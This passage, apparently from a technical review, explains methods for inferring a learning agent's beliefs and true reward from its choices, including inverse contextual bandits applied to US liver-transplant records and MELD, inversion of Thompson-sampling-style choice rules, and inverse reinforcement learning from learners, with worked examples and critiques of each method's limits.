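A method could estimate beliefs more accurately than another and still predict behaviour less well. Hüyük and colleagues also compared each method's predicted choice probabilities with the agent's real ones, using a score that is roughly the extra log loss caused by the method's errors. On the sampling agent, Bayesian ICB scored 0.024, fixed-reward inference 0.025 and nonparametric ICB 0.036. Nonparametric ICB therefore predicted choices worst, even though it estimated beliefs more accurately than fixed-reward inference did. An observer of real clinicians sees only their choices, and might be unable to tell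 from them which method estimated the beliefs correctly.

### The true reward

The uniform guess had an error of 0.477 in the true reward parameter. Fixed-reward inference had errors between 0.224 and 0.266 on the seven agents. Bayesian ICB had errors between 0.121 and 0.161 on five of them. These five included the stepping agent, whose abrupt change it had failed to follow, so a method can estimate the true reward roughly correctly even when it describes poorly how the agent's beliefs changed.

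The advantage shrinks on the linear agent (0.225 against 0.266) and nearly disappears on the regressing agent (0.246 against 0.251, with standard errors of 0.02). The regressing agent moves from its starting weights to the true ones and back at a steady rate, so its average weights are halfway between the two, about 0.24 from the true ones. Both methods therefore did about as well as an observer who averaged the agent's weights over the record and took the result as the true reward. Bayesian ICB can improve on that average when later beliefs rest on more evidence than earlier ones, but this agent's later beliefs get steadily worse.

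T-REX, which learns a reward function from examples ranked from worse to better, had errors of 1.43 to 1.48, about three times that of the uniform guess. Without a ranking, it treats later examples as better than earlier ones, which sounds reasonable for a learning agent.

T-REX can go wrong here because the patients change as well as the learner. Suppose that early in the record the agent must choose between a patient who would gain five years of life from a liver and one who would gain eight, and it wrongly picks the first. Much later, having learned the true weights, it must choose between two sicker patients who would gain two and three years, and it rightly picks the second. The later decision is better, but its reward is lower. T-REX would infer that the features of the patient who gained three years are worth more than those of the patient who gained five. These reversals are very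 common because the contexts don't depend on the agent's choices.

### When behaviour changes overnight

A new allocation rule can change practice on the day it takes effect. Hüyük and colleagues simulated such abrupt changes using the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score that estimates a patient's risk of dying soon without a transplant. Over 2,500 organ arrivals, their simulated clinicians first considered only waiting time, then followed MELD perfectly for the middle third, and then returned to waiting time.

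Nonparametric ICB had an error of 0.308 and followed both switches, even though it assumes that beliefs drift. Fixed-reward inference had an error of 1.158, and the change-point method with five periods had an error of 0.310. The 0.002 difference between nonparametric ICB and the change-point method is much smaller than their standard errors (0.024 and 0.032), so the two effectively tied, although Hüyük and colleagues describe nonparametric ICB, their own method, as the most accurate in this test. An observer might still prefer nonparametric ICB because it doesn't require choosing a number of periods. With ten periods instead of five, the change-point method's error rose to 0.369.

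### Weights from real transplants

Hüyük and colleagues applied nonparametric ICB to real records from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for organ matching in the United States. The records covered 308,912 liver patients registered between 1995 and 2020. The researchers removed patients who never had a transplant, cases where the patient or donor was under 18, and patients with missing values, which left 31,059 patients. From these they drew 2,500 organ arrivals at random, an average of about 100 a year. For each organ, the candidates were the patient who received it and two others drawn from those waiting at the time.

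They reported the results as relative importance, which is the size of one feature's weight divided by the sum of the sizes of all eight:

importance of feature i = |βᵢ| / (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β₈|)

In 2000, INR and creatinine were the least important features. Their importance rose greatly during the 2000s, fell somewhat towards the end of the decade, and rose again from 2015. Bilirubin's importance did not start to rise until 2008.

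Hüyük and colleagues match this with the history of MELD, which the United States adopted in 2002. The score is

MELD = 10 × (0.957 ln creatinine + 0.378 ln bilirubin + 1.120 ln INR + 0.643)

where ln is the natural logarithm. They attribute the first rise to the new score and the later fall to the growing use of exception points. These give extra priority to patients whose blood tests understate their need, such as many with liver cancer, so the more patients have them, the less the blood tests decide. In 2015 the network limited exception points, and the importance of INR and creatinine went up again. The algorithm had no information about any of these events.

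The 2015 change would certainly push in that direction. The new rule took effect on 8 October 2015, according to *Revised liver policy regarding HCC exception scores*, a notice from UNOS, the organisation that ran the network. The rule capped exception scores for liver cancer at 34 and made new applicants wait six months on the score from their blood tests before they received an exception score of 28. The stated aim was a better balance between patients with liver cancer and those ranked by their blood tests.

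Other parts of the match are looser. MELD replaced the Child-Turcotte-Pugh score. According to *Revision of MELD to Include Serum Albumin Improves Prediction of Mortality*, the old score already included INR and bilirubin but not creatinine. Creatinine's low importance in 2000 is therefore expected, but INR's is more surprising. One possible reason is that the old score sorted each measurement into only three grades, as *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* describes, so even quite large differences in INR could leave a patient's priority unchanged.

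The bilirubin result is even harder to explain. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that bilirubin's importance went unnoticed at first because it has a smaller weight in MELD than the other two tests. But a smaller weight doesn't always mean a smaller effect on the score, since bilirubin can vary more. OPTN's *Allocation of Livers* (2012) works through the score of a hypothetical patient with a creatinine of 1.9, a bilirubin of 4.2 and an INR of 1.2. The total is 20 points, of which creatinine contributes 6.1, bilirubin 5.4 and INR 2.0.

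A feature's share can also change when its own weight does not. If the weight on INR stays at 2 while the other seven fall from a total of 8 to a total of 4, the importance of INR rises from 20 to 33 percent. Hüyük and colleagues partly address this for the first rise, because they found that the weights themselves became increasingly positive after MELD was introduced. They do not report the same check for the fall or for the rise after 2015. They also describe waiting time as the dominant factor before MELD, but it is not among the eight features, so the results can't show its decline.

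Hüyük and colleagues warn that an observer should have a hypothesis about what changed, and when, before running the method, and that searching the output for trends and then explaining them is not a valid use of it. The rise of INR and creatinine after 2002 meets this standard, since anyone who had read the MELD formula could have predicted it, but the account of bilirubin does not. Explanations are also easy to find because liver allocation has changed so often. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, lists changes in 2002, 2005, 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2016 in its *Liver Timeline*, so any bend in a curve between 2002 and 2016 falls within two and a half years of one of them.

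### Belief or compliance?

Even a good match with MELD may have little to do with what clinicians believed. Suppose every transplant surgeon in the country held the same views in 2005 as in 2000 about which patients benefit most, but a new national rule sent livers to patients with high INR and creatinine. Those patients would receive more livers, and ICB would infer a growing weight on both features, just as it would if the surgeons' beliefs had changed. In Hüyük and colleagues' simulation of an overnight change, clinicians also switch because they comply with a policy.

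How much this matters depends on how much choice the rules left. OPTN's 2012 policy describes the allocation system as mandatory. The system ranked the most urgent emergencies first and then other candidates from highest to lowest MELD score, moving from local to regional to national candidates in a prescribed sequence. A computer program produced the list by removing candidates whose size or blood type was incompatible with the donor's and ranking the rest (OPTN, 2012). ICB assumes that someone compared three patients and chose one, but nobody did this. The published description of the liver study does not mention checking whether the two patients drawn for comparison were eligible for the organ.

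Organisations that recover organs could depart from the list to place a liver quickly, but such departures seem to have been uncommon for most of the period. Wehrle, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Sequence Allocation in Liver Transplantation*, found that these departures became more common each year from 2013 to 2023. Henson, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024*, put the rate at 5 percent in 2019 and 18 percent in 2024. The ICB data end in 2020, so they mostly predate the sharp increase.

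If clinicians thought a patient's score from blood tests understated the urgency of their case, they could ask a regional review board for a higher one. The fall in the importance of INR and creatinine in the late 2000s may therefore reflect some clinical judgement, although exceptions for liver cancer followed set criteria.

The surgeon or physician responsible for the patient also made the final decision on whether to use a liver, and refusals were common. *Closing the loop in medical decision support by understanding clinical decision-making* (Qin, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) reports that clinicians reject up to half of the organs offered to the first-ranked patient. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* cites a US study with a higher figure for livers, in which only 37.4 percent of 23,740 organs went to the first-ranked candidate.

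That leaves clinicians plenty of room for judgement, but the recorded allocations still depend on the ranking. If every offer had the same 37.4 percent chance of acceptance, nine livers in ten would go to one of the first five people on the list. In practice some livers go much further down, because a liver that one team considers too risky will often worry the next team as well. Even then, the recipient is someone who was offered the liver because of their place in the ranking and whose clinicians accepted it. ICB's weights reflect both the ranking and the clinicians' decisions, and for features that are part of the MELD formula, the ranking probably accounts for most of the change.

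One could instead treat the whole transplant system, including the committees that write the rules, as the agent. On that view, the system learned that MELD predicts deaths on the waiting list and changed its behaviour accordingly, so the new weights do express a new belief. This use of "belief" is coherent and fits the earlier caution that ICB describes effective behaviour, not real intentions. But an observer can read that belief in the policy's formula. The inferred weights are more useful for finding where practice departed from the formula, as it did when exception points spread. A policy-maker could act on such departures without settling what anyone believed.

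Hüyük and colleagues justify their linear reward model by pointing out that scores such as MELD drive real allocation decisions. The use of these scores is a good reason to expect a weighted sum to fit the data, but also the main reason to doubt that the weights came from clinicians' experience of rewards.

Decisions to accept or decline an offer are better evidence of clinicians' beliefs. The three researchers who developed ICB also worked on the study by Qin and colleagues, which takes the ranking as given and models only the clinician's answer, using 190,525 offers. It allows the weights to differ between patients but not to change over time. The memory model of Chan and colleagues, described earlier, tracks changes in such decisions. If a transplant centre starts accepting livers it used to refuse while the ranking rule stays the same, the rule can't explain the change, and the centre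 may well have changed its view of how much those livers can help its patients.

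## When do an agent's choices stop revealing its beliefs?

An observer may be unable to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, even when those beliefs drive every choice. The problem gets worse as the agent learns. When an agent has no clear preference between two options, how often it picks each one shows how it compares them. Once it has settled on a favourite, it picks that option nearly every time, whether it thinks the alternative is somewhat worse or far worse.

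Petriconi and colleagues work out when an observer can still recover the learner's beliefs. Their learner has a fixed set of options, like the friend at the casino. For each option, they try to recover the estimated gap, which is how much worse the learner thinks that option is than a reference option. The reference is the option the learner picked most often over the whole record, because an observer who sees no rewards can't tell which option is really best. Guo and colleagues use the same kind of record to estimate the true gaps, a separate problem with its own limits.

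### What the observer needs

The observer needs the full list of the learner's actions and an estimate of how likely the learner was to pick each option in each round. The observer also needs the variance of the reward noise and the learner's prior covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain the learner was about each option at the start and how similar it expected the options to be. The observer does not need the rewards or the learner's starting estimates of them.

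The observer must also assume a rule that turns beliefs into choices. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, but with more than two options that probability has no simple formula. Petriconi and colleagues therefore build on an approximation from Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *LITE*:

probability of picking option a = Φ((mₐ − k) / sₐ)

Here mₐ is the learner's estimate of the option's average reward and sₐ is its uncertainty about that estimate, as a standard deviation. Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a score of 1 into 0.841. The threshold k is the same for every option and is set so that the probabilities add up to 1.

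An option is best if its reward is at least as high as the highest reward on offer. The learner is uncertain about that highest reward, and the formula replaces it with a single number, k. Menet and colleagues justify this by showing that the maximum of many uncertain quantities varies relatively little.

Petriconi and colleagues allow other increasing functions in place of Φ. Their main simulations use one with a proven no-regret guarantee, which Φ lacks.

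### Working backwards

Since Φ is an increasing function, each probability corresponds to exactly one score, and the observer can look it up. The rest is algebra:

scoreₐ = Φ⁻¹(probability of picking a) = (mₐ − k) / sₐ

mₐ = sₐ × scoreₐ + k

The observer doesn't know k, but it cancels when one estimate is subtracted from another. For a reference option r,

estimated gap = mᵣ − mₐ = sᵣ × scoreᵣ − sₐ × scoreₐ

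As in Bayesian ICB, the observer can work out the learner's uncertainties from its actions alone. If the options are independent and the prior and noise variances are both 1, the uncertainty about an option after N tries is 1/√(1 + N). This is 0.2 after 24 tries and about 0.4 after five.

Suppose the learner picks A with probability 0.841 and B with probability 0.159, and its uncertainties are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The scores are 1 and −1, so the learner's estimate for A exceeds its estimate for B by 0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × (−1) = 0.6. The estimates might be 0.7 and 0.1, or 5.2 and 4.6. The observer can't tell which, because adding the same amount to every estimate leaves every choice probability unchanged.

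With exact inputs the recovered gap is exact, and in the simulations it matched the learner's real estimate to within the computer's rounding error.

### Why near-certain choices reveal so little

In practice the observer only has estimates of the probabilities, and a small error has a much larger effect when the probability is near 0 than when it is near 0.5. If the observer estimates a probability of 0.500 as 0.491, the score moves by about 0.02. If the observer estimates 0.010 as 0.001, an error of the same size, the score moves by about 0.76. For an option with an uncertainty of 0.4, the first error changes the recovered gap by 0.01 and the second by 0.31.

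Errors are also hard to avoid when the probability of a choice is near zero. If a learner picks an option with probability 0.010, there is about a 37 percent chance that it won't pick that option at all in 100 choices. An observer who estimates probabilities from frequencies would then estimate zero, which corresponds to an infinite gap.

The same difficulty arises with a different learner when the unknown is its learning rate, which is how strongly it reacts to each loss. Aubert, Lehéricy and Reynaud-Bouret (2023) try to recover this rate in *On the convergence of the MLE as an estimator*. Their learner adds up its estimated losses for each option and makes a softmax choice based on the totals. Before adding a loss, the learner divides it by the probability of the choice that led to it, so an improbable error has a huge effect. In one simulation, the worse of two options has a loss of 0.8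 and the better one has a loss of 0. The learner's probability of picking the worse option starts at 0.5 and falls with each error to 0.38, 0.25, 0.11 and 0.014, then to less than one in a billion after the fifth.

Nearly all the information about the learning rate is therefore in the timing of a few mistakes, and a longer record hardly helps. Aubert and colleagues found that the larger estimation errors did not detectably fall when records grew from 500 to 30,000 choices. When they made the learner slower in longer records, they could get steadily better estimates by leaving out the later choices.

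Once a learner has settled on a favourite machine, its behaviour would be the same whether it rates the alternative slightly lower or much lower. Petriconi and colleagues argue that an observer therefore doesn't need to know the size of that gap. This is true while the options stay the same. But if the favourite starts paying 2 less and the learner finds out, it should switch if it rated the alternative 1 lower, but not if it rated it 3 lower.

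An observer who can change an agent's situation can learn about its beliefs by finding the point where its choice switches. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. The agent always takes the treatment with the higher expected benefit, so a single choice reveals only which one it prefers. If the observer varies the circumstances until the agent switches, the two expected benefits must be equal at the switching point, and the observer can solve that equation for the agent's implicit estimates of the treatments' effects. The method assumes that the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve, and it does not help someone who has only a record of past choices.

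### Which rounds count

Petriconi and colleagues apply their inversion only to "relevant" rounds, in which the learner picked something other than the reference option and both the picked option and the reference had a probability of at least a cut-off, γ. If the learner picked B in the worked example, that round is relevant at a cut-off of 0.1 but not at 0.2. Coverage is the fraction of all rounds that are relevant.

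A high cut-off keeps the observer away from the unstable region but limits which beliefs the observer can recover. Some of the simulations use γ = 0.4, which requires both probabilities to lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the normal version of the rule, the learner must then be close to indifferent, with an estimated gap of at most about a quarter of the sum of the two uncertainties.

In *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026) instead discard the early rounds and imitate the later ones, because they want the best policy and don't need the learner's earlier, mistaken beliefs.

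For a single relevant round, Petriconi and colleagues prove that

error in the gap ≤ (sᵣ + sₐ) × steepness × largest error in the probabilities

where the steepness is the most that a small change in probability can be magnified within the permitted range. In the worked example the uncertainties add up to 0.6. If the observer's probabilities are within 0.05 of the truth and the true ones must therefore lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the steepness is 5.7 and the recovered gap of 0.6 is wrong by at most 0.17.

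They also bound the average error over the whole record. The bound is the product of the steepness, the probability error, and the sum of two quantities that depend on how the learner learns. One reflects how fast its uncertainty falls, and the other is the fraction of rounds it spends on options other than the reference. Both tend to zero for the no-regret learners they consider, provided one option is truly best.

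This second guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because every round that isn't relevant counts as an error of zero. If 20 of 2,000 rounds are relevant and the recovered gaps in those rounds are wrong by 0.5 on average, the average error over the whole record is only 0.005. The average error will therefore be small for a learner that settles quickly, even if the observer recovers its beliefs badly. Petriconi and colleagues report the error on relevant rounds separately, and they warn against reading the very small averages in their eight-option simulations as a sign of better inversion.

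### Estimating the choice probabilities

A single action is very weak evidence of how likely the learner was to choose each option. An observer can estimate these probabilities more easily if the learner works in batches, choosing many times before it updates its beliefs. The probabilities stay fixed within a batch, so the observer can estimate them from how often the learner picked each option. Large online experiments often use batches because updating after every visitor is impractical.

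Petriconi and colleagues prove how accurate these frequencies must be. The table shows the results of their formula for a record of 20,000 choices among four options. The guarantee holds for every option and batch at once with 95 percent probability. The inversion bound holds only if the cut-off is more than twice the probability error.

| Choices per batch | Number of batches | Largest probability error | Cut-off must exceed |
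|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 40 | 0.094 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.064 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.043 | 0.09 |

With batches of 20, the guaranteed error would be 0.55, which is useless for a probability.

Larger batches give better estimates of the probabilities but fewer beliefs to estimate. The batched simulations covered these three batch sizes, with 100 runs each. The four options had true averages of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the noise variance was 1. The learner started with the same belief about every option, so in a first batch of 2,000 it tried each one about 500 times. Its uncertainty about each average was then about 0.045, while the best two options differed by 0.33. It would usually have gone from complete indifference to near-certainty in a single update, leaving almost no intermediate beliefs for the observer to recover.

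As the theory predicts, a higher cut-off made the inversion more stable and reduced coverage, while larger batches made the frequencies more accurate. The simulations can't fully separate this gain in accuracy from the effect of slower learning, because changing the batch size changes both.

For learners that update after every choice, as most do, Petriconi and colleagues tried estimating the current choice probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 actions. This has no theoretical guarantee, because the learner's beliefs change within the window. The estimates generally improved as the learner settled, which is also when its choices carry the least information about gaps. The reported gap errors include only rounds in which the estimated probabilities were within 0.10 of the true ones, a condition that can be checked in a simulation but not when observing a real learner.

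The problem may be avoidable when the learner is software. In another test, Petriconi and colleagues drew up to 500 extra choices from the learner at every round without letting it learn from them, as one could by running copies of a program. In other cases, the choice probabilities may be available directly. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes training a language model to generate each candidate answer with the probability that it is the best one. Anyone who can read that model's output probabilities has the input that is hardest to get from behaviour, but still needs the uncertainties.

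### Learners that follow a different rule

An observer can know the choice probabilities exactly and still recover the wrong gap, if the learner chooses by a different rule. Thompson sampling is a good test because the reference rule is meant to approximate it. With two options and independent normal beliefs, the probabilities of picking the option with the higher estimate are

Thompson sampling: Φ(gap / √(s_A² + s_B²))

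reference rule: Φ(gap / (s_A + s_B))

In the worked example, a Thompson sampler with an estimated gap of 0.6 would pick A with probability 0.91, compared with 0.84 under the reference rule. An observer who inferred the gap from the 0.91 using the reference rule would get 0.80. When the two uncertainties are equal, the observer's overestimate of the gap reaches 41 percent, even though the two rules' probabilities never differ by more than about 0.08.

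Petriconi and colleagues inverted Thompson sampling and two other randomised learners, Maillard sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration, which form their estimates differently from Thompson sampling. They gave the observer the exact probabilities, set the cut-off at 0.4 and ran each learner for 2,000 rounds. With two or four options, the errors were smallest for Thompson sampling and largest for Maillard sampling. The errors for Thompson sampling and Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration fell when the observer used Φ instead of the paper's main function.

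These results leave out the worst mismatches. The error bound applies only if the learner's probabilities never differ from the reference rule's by more than half the cut-off, and Petriconi and colleagues dropped every run that failed this test. With eight options and the normal function, only three of the 100 Maillard runs passed.

They also gave the observer a wrong prior variance for one option, ranging from a quarter of the true value to four times it. The recovered gaps were least accurate early on and generally improved. This follows from the formula for uncertainty. An observer who assumes a prior variance of 4 when it is really 1 starts with twice the correct uncertainty, but after 24 tries its uncertainty is 0.203, close to the correct 0.200. But an exploring learner also reveals most about its beliefs in the early rounds.

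A wrong noise variance would not correct itself in this way. If the learner assumes a noise variance of 4 and the observer assumes 1, the observer's uncertainties and the recovered gaps will both end up at half their correct size. Petriconi and colleagues do not report a test of this. Their tests generally make only one of the observer's inputs wrong, but an observer of a real learner would probably have several wrong at once.

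### People

Petriconi and colleagues apply the method only to simulated learners, not to people, animals or records from a working system. Experiments on human choice give some reasons to expect problems in applying it to people.

People seem to be drawn to uncertainty itself. In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* (Tomov, Truong and colleagues, 2020), 31 people chose repeatedly between two options after being told whether each option's payoff was fixed or variable. They leaned towards the variable option even when both had the same average payoff. In the fitted model, an extra unit of uncertainty about an option increased its appeal about as much as an extra unit of expected reward.

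Under the normal version of the reference rule, an agent is equally likely to pick either of two options with equal estimates, however much their uncertainties differ. An observer using the rule would therefore mistake curiosity about an option for a belief that it pays more. Suppose someone rates two options equally, with uncertainties of 0.2 and 0.4, but picks the less familiar one 60 percent of the time. The observer would infer that they think it is better by 0.15. The observer could add a term for curiosity to the rule, but would then have to estimate its size as well.

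How people choose also depends on how many choices they have left. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, showed people four payouts from a pair of slot machines and then gave them either one free choice or six. After seeing two payouts from each machine, people picked the one with the lower average more often when they had six choices. They had equally good evidence about the machines in both cases, and presumably equally good beliefs. The inversion would still produce a smaller estimated gap for the people with six choices.

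Wang and Wilson also presented each situation twice, several minutes apart, without telling the participants. People's two answers agreed more often than they would have if the variation in their choices were purely random. At least 14 percent of that variation came from consistent responses to what they had seen. An observer who pools similar situations to estimate a choice probability would treat those responses as random. Pooling is hard to avoid with people, because an experimenter can't ask someone the same question 500 times while their beliefs stay fixed.

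## When can the true reward be recovered by watching an agent learn?

A diner who always orders the fish shows that they like nothing else on the menu more, but not how much less they like the steak. Guo and colleagues point out that infinitely many reward functions can explain an expert's choices, and watching the expert for longer doesn't narrow them down.

Part of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which option is best. The relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter, because they determine what the diner should order when the fish runs out. A program with the right reward function can work out that order, unlike one that merely imitates the expert.

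An expert's choices reveal more about the reward when the options vary. In a contextual bandit, an expert might choose an option with features (1, 0) over one with (0, 1.9), but choose (0, 2.1) over (1, 0). If the reward weights on both features are positive, the first must be about twice the second. Doubling both weights would leave every choice unchanged, so their scale remains unknown.

A learner's mistakes can provide some of the information about the reward that an expert's behaviour leaves out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into situations, some of them dangerous, that an expert would avoid. An observer who sees only the expert has little evidence of how bad those situations are.

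An observer learns little from a mistake on its own, since it is just one more choice. The useful evidence is how the learner's behaviour changes afterwards. To interpret that change, the observer needs an account of how the learner responds to reward. The methods below differ mainly in how detailed that account must be.

### Inferring reward from improvement

In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) introduced a version of inverse reinforcement learning in which the observed agent is still learning. They wanted to recover the true reward and use it to outperform the learner. Their method assumes that the learner's policy improves as in entropy-regularised policy iteration, a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. At each step, the agent evaluates the long-run value of every action under its current policy,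 then forms a new policy by applying a softmax to those values.

An observer who knows the new policy can reverse that step:

value of A − value of B = (1/c) × ln(probability of A / probability of B)

where c is the consistency parameter. If c is 2 and the new policy picks A with probability 0.73 and B with probability 0.27, then the learner valued A about 0.5 higher. These values include later rewards as well as immediate ones, so the observer also has to work out where each action leads and subtract the later part. Jacq and colleagues tested their approach on several learning algorithms, and found that an observer trained on the recovered reward could outperform the agent it had watched.

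Ramponi and colleagues object that people and many learning algorithms don't improve steadily. They instead assume that the learner takes gradient steps, meaning that each update moves its adjustable policy parameters in the direction that increases expected reward fastest. A step that is too large can still make performance worse.

A learner with two options and one parameter θ shows how the inversion works. Let the probability of A be 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A gradient step then gives

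change in θ = learning rate × P(A) × P(B) × (reward of A − reward of B)

If θ moves from 0 to 0.2 with a learning rate of 0.4, then 0.2 = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × the difference in reward, so A's reward is higher by 2. The learner's probability of picking A has risen only from 0.50 to 0.55. The observer therefore knows how much better A is long before the learner picks it reliably.

When the reward is a weighted sum of several features, each step gives a set of equations of this kind, and the observer uses least squares to find the weights that fit them best. Once the learner's policy is optimal, the gradient is zero and the equations reduce to 0 = 0, so the method works only while the policy can still improve.

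In practice, the observer sees neither the parameters nor the learning rate. The method, LOGEL, first estimates a policy from each batch of recorded behaviour, then alternates between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights. The observer can't fully separate these two, because a learning rate of 0.4 with a reward difference of 2 produces the same step as a rate of 0.8 with a difference of 1. The observer can therefore recover only the relative sizes of the weights.

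Both methods assume that the true reward directly shapes every update, which makes the problem easier than it is for the bandit learners described earlier. The learner's policy is poor because it hasn't finished improving, not because the learner is mistaken about what is rewarded. A real learner estimates its gradient from a limited sample of experience, which adds noise, but the learner these methods assume has no separate belief about reward that could stay wrong.

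Ramponi and colleagues compared LOGEL with the earlier method on a small grid world with a different reward in each of five areas. LOGEL recovered the reward weights for four kinds of learner, including some that did not use gradient steps. The earlier method failed on one learner that did use gradient steps, and needed more steps than LOGEL on two others. LOGEL also found useful rewards in two simulated robot tasks, while the earlier method failed in one of them. The robot comparison favours LOGEL, because it only had to weight a short list of relevant features, while the earlier method had to fit a neural network.

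*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that the reward be a weighted sum of known features. It still assumes that the agent learns by gradient steps, and also that the learning rate is small and known to the observer. The policy therefore changes slowly, so the observer can estimate it by pooling neighbouring stretches of behaviour. Larger pools contain more data but mix more distinct policies. The same difficulty arises when an observer divides a record into periods.

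### When a learner gives up on an option

Guo and colleagues return to the bandit, where the learner can be wrong about the rewards. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and a single option has the highest average reward. The observer knows that average but not which option it belongs to. Knowing it rules out adding the same constant to every reward, so the observer only has to estimate how far each other option's average falls below the best.

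They prove a limit on how accurate any such estimate can be. If the learner is expected to try an inferior option n times, then

expected error in that option's average reward ≥ (1/16) × 1/√n

with a maximum of 1/16 when n is below 1. The proof covers options that either pay 1 or pay nothing, with the chance of paying between 1/4 and 3/4. For any such problem there is a second problem, with a different reward for the option in question, that an observer can't reliably tell apart from it. No method can have an error below the limit in both. The proof needs the pair because an observer who always guessed 0.4 would be exactly right whenever the answer happened to be 0.4.

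With 100 tries the limit is about 0.006, and with 10,000 it is about 0.0006. Real errors will usually be larger. The rate matters more than the constant, because halving the limit takes four times as many tries. The limit holds for every learning algorithm. It would hold even if the observer could see the rewards, because an observer can't find out more about an option than could be learned from the learner's own experience of it.

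Efficient learners are therefore hard to learn from. The number of times a good bandit algorithm tries an inferior option grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. To see four times as many of these tries as occur in the first 1,000 rounds, an observer would have to watch about a trillion rounds.

Many tries are not enough either. For example, a learner that explores and then commits might pick between two options at random for the first 10,000 of a million rounds, then stay with whichever gave the higher average reward. Its regret per round tends to zero as the record grows, whatever the rewards are. It tries each option about 5,000 times while exploring, so the lower limit on the error is below 0.001. But the observer learns only which option the learner finally preferred, and nothing about the size of the gap between their average rewards. The learner fixed the length of its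 exploration in advance, so it would have explored for just as long if the gap had been ten times as large.

The observer can recover the gap if the learner's exploration depends on the rewards it gets. In successive elimination, the learner tries every remaining option in turn and drops an option once its average falls far enough behind the leader's. "Far enough" means twice a margin of error, which shrinks as the learner gathers evidence:

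margin = √(2 ln T / n)

Here T is the planned number of rounds and n is the number of times the learner has tried each remaining option. When the learner drops an option, the difference in averages must be close to two margins, so the observer can estimate the gap from when the learner drops it. If T is 10,000 and the learner drops B after 295 tries, the margin is 0.25 and B is worse by about 0.5. If it drops B after 1,179 tries, the gap is about 0.25.

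Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learners never drop an option for good. They add a margin of error to each option's average and pick the option with the highest total, so they favour options they know little about. When a UCB learner tries B for the last time and then goes back to A, the two totals are nearly equal, so B's average is lower than A's by about the difference between their margins. For both algorithms, Guo and colleagues prove that the error falls almost as fast as the lower limit allows.

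These estimates depend on knowing the algorithm. A general rule, such as inferring a large gap whenever the learner tried an option only a few times, can rank the options, but its estimated gaps don't converge to the true ones however long the record is. An observer that knows the algorithm but not the constant in its margins can still recover the gaps up to a common scale. For example, it could conclude that one option is twice as far behind as another.

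In simulations with two options, learners that explored more had higher regret, and the observer made smaller errors. The squared error fell roughly in inverse proportion to regret. Guo and colleagues also used data on battery-charging protocols, with battery lifetime as the reward. Their method estimated the lifetimes for the inferior protocols from the order in which a simulated UCB learner tested protocols, and the estimates improved as the record grew. One protocol gave about the same battery lifetime in two temperature ranges. This lifetime was easier to estimate in the range where it was closer to the best protocol's, because the learner kept testing the protocol for longer.

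They leave randomised learners for later work, although people often choose at random to some extent.

### What a no-regret learner leaves open

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how much an observer can recover without knowing the learner's algorithm. Their most general assumption is that the learner is no-regret.

Under this assumption, the observer can easily find a good action. At each round, it can predict a reward of 1 for the learner's previous action and 0 for every other action. Acting on this prediction means copying the learner one round late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds the learner's regret by at most 1.

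The observer can't be sure of learning anything more. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a learner that picks A in every round. With two options, this behaviour fits at least two different reward functions:

- A and B each have a reward of 0.5.
- A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0.

The learner behaves identically in both cases, always choosing A with zero regret, so the observer must make the same estimate in both. The rewards (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) are about 0.71 apart, so that estimate must be off by at least 0.35 in at least one case. A longer record doesn't help, because it only contains more choices of A. The rewards sum to 1 in both cases, so the difference between them isn't the harmless kind that comes from adding a constant to every reward.

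A learner that picks A regardless of what happens is not sensible, because it would do very badly if B were better. But the learner that explores and then commits is no-regret whatever the rewards are, and its choices still don't reveal the size of the gaps. The no-regret assumption only describes how well a learner does in the long run, and an observer needs to know how the learner got there to recover the gaps.

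### Averaging over the learner's mistakes

An observer can learn more about the true reward from a learner that makes softmax choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the observer knows the consistency parameter c, that c stays fixed, and that the learner's estimate of reward converges to the true reward. Such a learner never stops picking inferior options. If c is 2 and A is better than B by 1, it will pick B about 12 percent of the time even after it has learned the rewards perfectly. Its average regret therefore never falls to zero, but the observer can work out from its continuing mistakes how much worse B is.

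The observer counts how often the learner has picked each option and finds the rewards that would produce those frequencies. For two options,

estimated advantage of A = (1/c) × ln(share of choices that were A / share that were B)

If the learner picked A 880 times out of 1,000 and c is 2, the estimate is 1.0. With more options, the same formula gives the difference between any two.

The observed share of A can differ from the share that the true reward would produce for two reasons, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues separate as follows:

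total error = (observed share − average of the learner's probabilities) + (average of the learner's probabilities − share under the true reward)

The first part, the predictor-learner error, comes from chance, since a learner that picks A with probability 0.5 won't pick it exactly half the time. The second part, the learner-oracle error, comes from the learner's mistaken beliefs. Collecting more choices reduces the first part whatever the learner believes, but the second shrinks only if the learner's beliefs improve.

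The earlier three-period example, with 100 choices per period, illustrates the difference. The table shows what the observer would estimate, ignoring random variation, if the learner kept its final, correct belief from then on.

| Choices so far | Learner's latest belief about A's advantage | Average probability of A so far | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
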